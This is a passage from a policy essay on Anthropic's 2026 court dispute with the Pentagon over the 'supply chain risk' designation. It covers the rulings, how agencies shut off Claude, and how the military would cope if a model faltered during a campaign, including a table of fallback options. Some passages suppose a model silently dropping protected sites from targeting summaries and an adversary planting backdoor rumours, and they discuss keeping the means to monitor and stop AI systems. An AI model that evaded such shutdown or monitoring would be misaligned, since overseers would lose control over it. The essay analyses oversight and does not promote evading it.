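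The majority also rejected the free speech argument. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. This contradicts Lin's reading of the events, although her ruling concerned the other law.

Neither ruling overrides the other, so the exclusion under the second law stands, and it was enough for the Pentagon to continue the removal. On April 8, the appeals court had already refused to suspend the exclusion, citing the "active military conflict." That decision kept defense contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely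 because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

The judges' questions at the May 19 hearing came closer to addressing the deactivation requirement than either ruling did. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, asked Anthropic's lawyer to set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the government still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable." Claude is unpredictable, but so are the models that replaced it, so this is a poor reason to prefer one company's model to another's. It does justify monitoring every learned system and keeping a way to stop it.

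The government's supporters have a stronger argument about control. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether the software will be available. But a restriction written into a contract is known beforehand, and this one had no technical means of enforcement. The officer's uncertainty was instead about whether Anthropic would renew the contract or supply the next model.

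The majority's broad definition could also discourage useful warnings. Amodei told the Pentagon that the two restrictions reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." A company that considers its model unreliable for a certain task may want the contract to exclude that task. The ruling gives it a reason to put the warning in a manual instead, where people are more likely to miss it. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by requiring suppliers to report known weaknesses and promising not to penalize them for doing so.

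### How an emergency would have differed

If Claude had begun to leave protected sites out of its summaries in March 2026, blocking it would have taken hours or days, as it did at civilian agencies. On February 27, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access immediately. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks across the department. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week.

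These agencies could act quickly partly because they mostly had less to lose. Even so, at least one worked out the consequences only afterwards. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." Finding out afterwards which tasks have stopped is a nuisance in an office, but a targeting cell in the third day of a war needs to know which tasks will stop before Claude is switched off.

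Someone would also have had to notice the fault before a block could be applied, and noticing it could have taken much longer than the block itself. Missing entries in a well-written summary are hard to spot. OpenAI's staff needed about three days to conclude that GPT-4o was misbehaving, even though it had 500 million weekly users and people were complaining openly on social media. Maven had far fewer users, who couldn't discuss their work in public, and Anthropic couldn't see their prompts. If a unit acts on a summary within two hours, even a block that takes ten minutes can't prevent what the unit did before someone noticed the fault.

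The president decided on February 27 to remove Claude, and written instructions took another six days to reach the Pentagon's offices. If the reason had been a dangerous fault, the response would probably have been faster, since a commander could have told a unit to stop using one feature that same hour. But commanders in the middle of a campaign would also have had reasons to wait. They might have kept Claude for drafting and translation and barred it from anything connected with targets, which would have disengaged the dangerous function without deactivating the model.

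The following estimates of what staff could have used instead are rough:

| Substitute in March 2026 | Ready within | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Claude model | Hours, if someone had kept an approved copy | It may have the same fault |
| Another company's model | Weeks at best, and probably months | Nobody has tested the prompts or trained the users |
| Maven without a language model | Hours, if the other functions work separately | It handles far fewer targets |
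| Staff working by hand | At once, if they are still in practice | It is slow, and skills may have faded |

If a new version of Claude had introduced a fault, the best first step would have been to go back to an earlier version. That option was useless in the actual dispute, where the objection was to the company, so in this respect a fault would have been easier to handle than the removal. Anthropic would also have had good reason to help, and even during the dispute it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

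If every version had shared the fault, staff would have had to work without a language model for a while. By GZERO Media's figures, Maven would then have handled about a fifth as many targets a day. A command that had planned its campaign around the higher number would have had to drop the other four-fifths of its targets or check them less carefully. Either choice can lead to deaths, so a commander might have been tempted to keep using a model with a known fault.

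An enemy could exploit this dependence without tampering with the software. If a hostile intelligence service had planted convincing evidence that Claude contained a backdoor, the Pentagon would have had to either keep relying on Claude or fight without it during the investigation. With several suppliers, it could have used another model while it investigated.

The Pentagon now says it wants several models, which is the most useful change to come out of the dispute. But a second model can serve as a fallback only if it already runs on the same classified network and staff have tried their own prompts on it. Staff then have to repeat those tests whenever a workflow or any of the models changes. In the earlier example with 50 steps, testing three models instead of one raises the checking time from 750 hours to 2,250. An office short of time will be tempted to test only the model it uses every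 day.

Several models can also share a fault. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so three models may all misread the same abbreviation or rely on the same outdated map. Switching models would then change the wording of the answer without correcting the mistake. For the few outputs that could get people killed, such as a check against a list of protected sites, a simple database search without a language model is a better backup than another company's chatbot.
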